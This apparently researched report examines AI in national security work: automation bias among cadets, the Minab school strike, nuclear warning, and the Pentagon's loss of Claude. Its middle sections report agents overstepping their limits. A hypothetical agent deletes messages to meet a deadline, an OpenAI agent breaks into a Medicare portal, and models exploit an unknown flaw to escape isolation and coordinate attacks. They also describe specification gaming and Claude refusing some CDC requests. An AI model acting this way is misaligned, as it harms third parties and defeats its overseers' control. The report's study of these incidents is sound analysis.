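Horowitz and Kahn gave this task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

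The pattern fits the theory, but changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy.

The second experiment is more useful because it separates good changes from bad ones. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. They calculated error rates only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide.

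| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (statistical estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it wasn't (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

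The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives this explanation only limited support, because a person's background in AI did not predict errors once they accounted for whether the person was a cadet. The difference could also come from the kind of people West Point admits, the cadets' motivation, or the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

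The last row of the table is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper describes a filter for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 rounds, and there would be only about 519 without the filter, since 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and 44% of those rounds came with AI advice. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right from the start and stuck to her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer.

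Neither sample can show how staff would behave in a crisis. The cadets were about 22, had never commanded anyone in a war, and spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey that earned them a few bonus points. Ten rounds are too few to show how months of mostly correct advice affect a person's attention. The experiment also didn't test omissions. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a safeguard, because an officer who sees the recommendation first may never form his own view.

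Some of these differences might make real staff more careful. Horowitz and Kahn point to research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. In the experiments, two groups given the same wrong advice differed a good deal in how often they followed it, so armed forces do not have to accept the bias as fixed.

### Intelligence analysis

American intelligence analysts work under two directives meant to let readers check their judgements. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish what the intelligence shows from what they assume. Its scale of likelihood is similar to the British yardstick and defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires citations and encourages descriptions that help a reader judge,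 for example, whether a source saw something or only heard about it.

An AI summary can lose the details that show how far to trust a report. Suppose a report states that a source with second-hand access and a mixed record heard in March that a brigade might move to the border. A language model that has to fit forty such reports onto one page could easily turn this into "The brigade is preparing to move to the border." This version omits the source's access, his record, the date and the word "might" because they take up space and don't look like the main point. A reviewer who reads only the summary will find nothing wrong with the sentence. To catch the problem, she has to read the original report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

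Summaries can also hide that several reports come from the same person. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the brigade will move at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each independent report is three times as likely to appear if the move is real, so it triples the odds.

- Three independent reports give odds of 27 to 4, or about 87%.
- Three reports that all repeat one source count once, and give odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

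On the American scale, this is the difference between "very likely" and "unlikely". If the summary has "three reports indicate" but leaves out where the reports came from, the reader can't tell which rating is right.

Human analysts make the same mistakes. The standards exist partly because analysts made them before the 2003 Iraq war, when American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The directives apply to whatever an analyst publishes, however she drafted it. The weak point is earlier, when she chooses which of several hundred reports to open from their summaries alone.

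Some searches are hard to review even with the originals at hand. Clearview AI, which has offered its facial recognition system to Ukraine, claims to have 10 billion face images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues describe the system's overall reliability as unclear. If it wrongly matched only one in 100 million faces, a search of 10 billion images would still return about 100 strangers, all of whom would look very much like the wanted man because the system selects for resemblance. An officer who compares the two photographs by eye is repeating the system's test less accurately. He needs other evidence, such as where the stranger was on the day in question.

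### Targeting

Armed forces have used AI to help select targets in at least three recent wars. According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations. In Gaza, Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports on Lavender claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and believe that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the reviewers may have followed their rules, and the problem was the rules themselves. Training reviewers to resist automation bias, which is a fault in a person's judgement, would not have changed a threshold that their commanders had set.

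The best-documented error occurred in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, when Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

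In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the AI system Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because people had given Maven outdated data.

Bloomberg later described the findings of an internal Pentagon inquiry, citing officials involved in it. The officials blamed old intelligence, rushed preparation and cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. They also said that some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on AI. These personnel expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's report.

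If that account is right, Minab is an error of omission, because staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was current. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, so the staff may have been relying on a check that Palantir never claimed to provide. Human review reportedly caught changes at the site as early as 2019, but the analyst recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

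The inquiry was still unpublished in late October 2026, so people outside the Pentagon can support some claims about Minab much better than others.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Missiles hit a working school beside a military base | Established |
| American forces used Maven in the campaign | Established |
| The targeting database still listed the site as military | Reported by several outlets, from unnamed officials |
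| Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Reported by Bloomberg, from officials involved in the inquiry |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Reported by Bloomberg, not officially confirmed |
| An AI system decided on the strike by itself | No public evidence |
| The strike was a war crime | A UN-backed mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe so |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They may well be right, but that would establish only who was responsible, because a person can make the final decision on a target without looking at a recent photograph of it.

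Commanders may also find it hard to learn from such errors afterwards. Annett and Giordano warn of a feedback loop in which the data systems that informed a strike also report its effects. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a damage report drawn from that database would record that a barracks was destroyed.

### Nuclear warning

Nuclear warning is the usual example in arguments for keeping a human in the loop, because people have overruled false alarms before. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack after data from a training scenario got into the live system. Officers checked directly with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning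 as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he had doubts about the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

Neither system used AI in the modern sense, but the cases show what people need to catch a computer's error. The Americans had a second source of information that didn't depend on the faulty computer. Petrov had less to go on, but he knew the system's weaknesses and had his own idea of what an attack would look like. Software that merged satellite and radar data into one "probability of attack" could leave reviewers without a separate source to check, and years of accurate warnings would probably weaken the independent judgment that Petrov relied on.

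Official commitments cover some of this. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American wording is stronger than the agreement with Xi because "informing" also covers the people who assess the warning, whereas a president who freely made the decision on the basis of a false alarm would still comply with the agreement.

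A simulation from February 2026 suggests that language models would be poor advisers in such a crisis. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three commercial models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. The models had information only about the game's world, and no human reviewed their choices, so the result doesn't show how often a real officer would accept such advice. It suggests that an officer would sometimes have to reject it, perhaps within minutes.

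### Can training and better design repair human review?

Governments mostly rely on training. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results give this approach some support. Kahn and colleagues conclude that education can reduce certain biases, and that the classic literature on crisis decisions may be too pessimistic in treating them as innate.

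Design can also help. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Adding an explanation to each recommendation is less reliable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A better screen might hide the system's answer until the officer has entered his own, as the aircraft experiments did, or show the date of the newest image next to each target. At Minab, a date might have prompted somebody to ask for a newer image.

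Sceptics reply that these measures will fail because waiting for an officer to form his own view takes time, and armed forces buy AI largely to save time. NATO STO, the alliance's research organisation, warns in a symposium summary that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)". Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, supports faster adoption, yet concludes that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation. People may also come to rely on the new safeguards. After Minab, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag problems "that human review may have missed". They will probably catch some old records, but staff who already expected Maven to flag dated intelligence now have more reason to, and may look less carefully for problems the new tools can't detect.

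NATO's study of what "meaningful human control" of military AI requires takes a position between these views. The Science and Technology Organization released the study, carried out by a research group, on 14 January 2026. The group treats control as a property of the people, the machine and the organisation together, which needs attention throughout a system's life, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), so adding an approval button at the end would not be enough. The group identifies 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, training for organisations and ways to measure how well operators understand the situation. It stresses that no solution is universal, as Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* notes, and hopes that others will turn the methods into practical solutions.

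Both sides could settle part of the argument by measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Airport security services do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. An office that plants fake threats to test its detector could also plant wrong assessments to test its reviewers, with a safeguard to remove any that pass before someone acts on them. The planted errors would also help bored reviewers stay attentive, because someone who meets an error every few days has a reason to keep looking. The test should include assessments that omit something important, since Minab seems to have been that kind of failure and the West Point experiment did not cover it.

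If the catch rate is low, training is worth trying first, provided reviewers have enough time and an independent source to check against. If they have only 14 minutes and the system's own summary, training would mainly make them more aware of how little they can check. The office would then have to slow down, hire more people, or accept that most of the machine's output isn't really reviewed.

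## AI agents that exceed their instructions

Even weak human review depends on a pause between a system's output and the action that follows. Someone who gets a bad ranking of messages can still read the messages themselves, and a strike on a bad target still needs an officer's order. An AI agent shortens or removes that pause because it acts on other systems as it works and may finish before anyone checks what it did.

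### From a goal to an unauthorised action

Suppose the triage office gives an agent the goal of sorting the day's 30,000 messages by nine in the morning. The agent has to move messages between folders, so the office gives it permission to change files in the storage system, which happens to include deleting them. At three in the morning the storage fills up and the sorting stops. The agent deletes the 28,800 messages it has ranked lowest so it can continue sorting, and it finishes on time.

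Nobody authorised the agent to delete the messages, but the circumstances that led to the deletion were ordinary. The agent's goal was reasonable, it needed its access permissions to do its job, and disks often fill up. The office hadn't told it to keep every message because a human clerk would have known to. The office could redo a bad ranking the next day, but it can't recover the messages unless somebody kept a copy.

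The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described a smaller real case in August. An agent booking a gym session for its user also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD calls this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant. Ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make it more likely.

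Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, a ten-step task goes wrong about 1% of the time and a 500-step task about 39% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent. A person who spent a minute approving each of the 500 steps would need more than eight hours. Owners therefore tend to require approval only for risky steps, which they must identify in advance. The triage office might well have listed changing stored files as safe.

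### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November 2026. An OpenAI agent, running internally without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information retrieved included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

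| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness, inform ASD and take the portal offline | 88 |
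| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

Australia's own defences did not detect the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The article describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian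 inquiry* reports. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during tests, and it told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Some accounts of the case conflict. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, first said that the agent's contact with other government websites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal", but the released documents describe a failed attempt to get non-public data there. Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue* reports that OpenAI had asked its agents to find weaknesses in systems, while the documents describe research on medical spending. The documents are probably the better source. If the agent was asked to find weaknesses and found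 one, it exceeded its instructions much less.

### Hugging Face and the British tests

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of a more serious one. On 21 July it disclosed that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were pursuing a goal in a cyber security test and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, according to Sibenco's summary. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations after receiving internet access by mistake during tests.

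Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute evaluated agents from both companies. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), the agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. Sibenco describes these actions as directed at real people and organisations. With so few runs, the result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15%.

OpenAI's own review suggests that such actions are much rarer. It covered billions of test and training runs, and by early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. But the review counts only the actions OpenAI found, and the two sets of runs probably involved very different tasks, so a ministry can't use either figure as the rate for its own agents.

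### How governments classified the events

Services Australia treated the Medicare breach as a cyber incident. Its staff rated the impact "low", and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said that the breach had no regulatory implications. When the minister's office asked the next day whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because his team was working "from a cyber incident perspective".

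The "low" rating was right by the usual measures of a cyber incident. Cyprus Mail lists earlier Australian breaches for comparison, including a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank that exposed data on about 9.7 million people. But the rating measures harm to the victim, and this case was unusual because of how the intruder behaved. An airline that rated a near collision "low" because nobody was hurt would learn little from it. OpenAI's staff had made a similar choice. Kwon told the inquiry that they thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and so wanted to contact technical staff. That choice helps explain why the email went to a public inbox and took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

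Ministers then commissioned a rapid review of what they called, more broadly, an AI-driven cyber incident. On 10 November they accepted all 18 of its recommendations without publishing its findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", and another is to explore ways of encouraging companies to report near misses. Misaligned behaviour here means actions that an AI system's users did not intend, so the phrase could cover the triage agent, which deleted messages without hacking anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these plans set no reporting rule or start date.

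The review also treats the breach as a failure by the company that made the agent. Under the review, officials are to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Existing law had little effect. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government also plans legislation, due in 2027, to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties.

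The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is treating AI that goes out of control partly as a consumer protection matter. It is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, according to an unnamed source cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so that disclosure can't have prompted them. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September but had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

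Consumer law fits a chatbot that misleads its buyers better than the Medicare breach, because no consumer had bought that agent and the government it intruded on had no part in the test. The FTC could still ask whether OpenAI described its safeguards honestly, but a company can do so and still have an agent that breaks into other systems.

The US also treated AI incidents as a diplomatic matter. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, it announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could let one government tell the other, before it retaliates, that an intrusion came from an agent nobody had sent. The first government can do this only if it knows about the intrusion. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording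 it, and a company may be no quicker to tell its own government.

The Australian Signals Directorate has used the language of both attacks and accidents. It published an alert called *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. In October it warned in its annual threat report that "new threats have emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, although an unintended action can't be a threat in the strict British sense. But in the summary of key actions in its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, the Directorate tells organisations to prepare for "malicious uses of AI by adversaries" and leaves out accidents.

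### What security agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May, seven weeks before the Medicare breach. It covers five kinds of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*). Privilege risks concern what an agent has permission to do. Behaviour risks include specification gaming, deception and goals that don't match the user's (Security on Screen, *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*).

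The triage office had a privilege problem and a behaviour problem, and it is useful to separate them. The office gave the agent more permission than sorting required, and the agent used that permission in a way no one wanted.

The agencies' main advice to organisations is never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access" and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Cybersecurity Dive). After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice, recommending minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and continuous monitoring of agents.

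This is sensible advice for the triage office, which could have given its agent permission to move files but not to delete them. It would have done less to prevent the Medicare breach, because research on public medical spending sounds like a low-risk, non-sensitive task that even a cautious manager would probably have approved. The advice is also meant for organisations that build or run agents. Services Australia was not running this one, so it could have followed all of the advice and still been breached.

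A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes the agencies' concern with critical infrastructure and defence. Much of the work in a control room or a targeting cell is sensitive and not low-risk, so the advice, taken literally, would keep agents out of most of it. Yet in its targeting doctrine, the Pentagon already anticipates AI that initiates actions under human monitoring.

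The first publication from Australia's AI Safety Institute, a study by the Gradient Institute, examined agents that cross organisational boundaries. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered the study on 12 August. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by that day, but the AI Safety Institute did not learn of it for another five weeks.

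### Access control or loss of control?

One can describe all of these incidents as ordinary failures of access control, the limits on who can reach what. The Medicare portal was an old system with a weakness, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Anthropic's models should not have had internet access. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the access controls worked and the agent got nothing. On this view, agents are another kind of intruder, and the familiar remedies are fixing the software, restricting permissions and keeping tests off the internet. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also objects to talking about AI tools as if they were people. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

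No one told the Medicare agent to break in. Most software reports an error and stops when it is refused access. When the health institute refused this agent, it went on to another government site and got in. The institute's barrier worked, but the agent's response also showed a problem with the agent, which moved on to a weaker target. At Hugging Face, the agents first had to exploit a flaw unknown at the time to get past a barrier that OpenAI had built around them. People who set up access controls rely on knowing roughly what the software can reach, which they can't know if it can find new ways out.

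"Loss of control" can also be an overstatement. In March the US Director of National Intelligence warned of machines that "autonomously violate" American interests, which suggests something close to rebellion. Nothing in the released documents suggests that the Medicare agent resisted being stopped. OpenAI didn't try to stop it, apparently because no one was watching closely enough to notice what it was doing.

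Describing the failure as one of access control is probably good enough for a website's owner, since the same repairs keep out both AI agents and human intruders. It is a poor description for whoever runs the agent, because fixing the portal protects Medicare's statistics but leaves the agent just as likely to try to get into another site.

Repeating the British tests on newer models, with the same tasks and access, would help settle the argument. If better-trained agents stop when they are refused, the behaviour is a defect that developers can fix. If they cross as many boundaries as before but in ways that are harder to spot, access control alone will look much less adequate.

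### If an agency had depended on the agent

Most of these incidents happened during developers' own tests and internal work. None of the victims depended on the agent that harmed them, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about governments that rely on agents.

National security assessments that draw on the Medicare breach could overstate the danger of AI agents, because the agent involved lacked safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. A product that a ministry buys may behave better. The assessments could also understate the danger, because few ministries can investigate a breach the way OpenAI did. The company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, with about 7,000 dedicated processors. Even with access to its own records, OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach.

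Dependence would also make such an incident harder to contain. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day its staff confirmed the weakness. This was fairly easy because the portal mainly serves researchers, and officials were discussing its retirement a day later. The triage office would find it harder to switch off the agent that had deleted its messages, because its six readers could get through only 4% of the next day's traffic on their own.

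## Shared suppliers and sudden loss of service

The triage office could also lose its AI without deciding to switch it off. The company that runs the system might have an outage or stop selling to governments, and the six readers would then face 30,000 messages a day by themselves. There are four main causes of such a failure:

- Technical outage: a data centre loses power, or a bad update crashes the service.
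- Shared flaw: the service keeps running, but a fault in one model gives all its users the same wrong output at the same time.
- Withdrawal: the supplier ends the service, or a government orders it to.
- Lost communications: the model works, but its users can't reach it, for example because an enemy is jamming their satellite link.

Engineers can usually end an outage within hours or days, but a withdrawal of service lasts until executives, ministers or judges change their minds.

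### Why three services can fail as one

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Suppose a ministry buys three AI services, each of which is down 1% of the time, and needs only one of them to work. If the outages are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's outages come from a cloud company that hosts all three. The cloud company is down 0.1% of the time, and all three services go down with it. Each service is also down 0.9% of the time for other reasons. These outages are still independent, so all three almost never coincide (0.009³ is less than one in a million). All three services are therefore down together about one-thousandth of the time.

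| | Independent outages | A tenth of outages shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one service is down | 1% of the time | 1% of the time |
| All three are down | 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Time without any service | 32 seconds a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| If one is down, chance that the other two are too | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

The ministry can't see this difference in the suppliers' reliability figures, which are 99% in both cases. A fourth service with the same host would barely help, because it would go down with the others. Moving one of the three to a separate host would cut the time without any service from 8.8 hours a year to about six minutes. To do that, the ministry has to know which host each supplier uses, and British officials warned in 2023 that suppliers can be opaque.

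The global IT outage of July 2024 was a common-cause failure but not an AI failure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some organisations took days to recover because technicians had to repair many machines one at a time.

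A hosted AI model would probably recover faster, since one repair in the data centre restores it for everybody. But a bad update that only made the model less accurate could take longer to notice.

### The same mistake everywhere

A model's flaws can affect everyone who uses it, including customers its developer didn't have in mind. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version rather than the government version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice or even negligence.

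An organisation might use a second model to check the first. If each is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case in 400. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so some errors will probably coincide. If both models make the same errors in 2% of cases and their other errors are independent, both are wrong in about 1 case in 48. A reader may take the models' agreement as confirmation even when both are wrong.

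### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon lost its main AI model, Claude, because of a government decision, although the model was working normally. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

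Both sides gave reasons that concern reliability. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He also said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is what Anthropic meant, that requirement would have been a serious problem for a commander with minutes to decide.

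On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation is for companies considered a danger, while using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The next day the United States began its campaign against Iran, in which commanders used Claude through Maven. The grace period is probably the best evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, because the government kept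 using a product it called a security risk during a war.

Civilian agencies had much less time. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", advice that would have been more useful before the order.

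### How far the military could switch

The Pentagon replaced Claude, though with some difficulty. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, so it needed to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. In mid-March, some military users were delaying the switch in the hope that the dispute would end, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

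The switch took less time than that. On 10 September, nine days after the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

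Both men have an interest in describing the switch as a success. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster, but that is little evidence of how often any of the models is wrong. Saunders may have been too pessimistic about the speed of the switch, or the Pentagon may have tested the replacements less thoroughly than it normally would.

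The Pentagon had other advantages that a smaller organisation might lack: six months, rival companies that wanted its business, and a contractor able to rebuild the software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also repeatedly offered to help with the move. The case therefore shows that a rich customer can replace a model within months, but not what would happen if the model disappeared overnight during a war.

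### Two courts and two answers

Two courts have ruled on the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court also found, more importantly for dependence, that once a copy of Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The government offered no evidence against this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

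Anthropic therefore couldn't have switched off the copies the Pentagon already had, but it could have declined to supply the next version or trained new restrictions into it. Such concerns mattered to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Good intentions made no difference because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

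Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as possible sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Like the Department of Energy's category for supply chain compromise, this label describes a hostile supplier, and officials had no separate label for a supplier that openly refuses.

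For planning purposes, Katsas has a point, because a unit that loses its model needs a replacement whatever the supplier's motives were. But the Pentagon could have prepared for such a loss without the designation. The California court noted that the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier.

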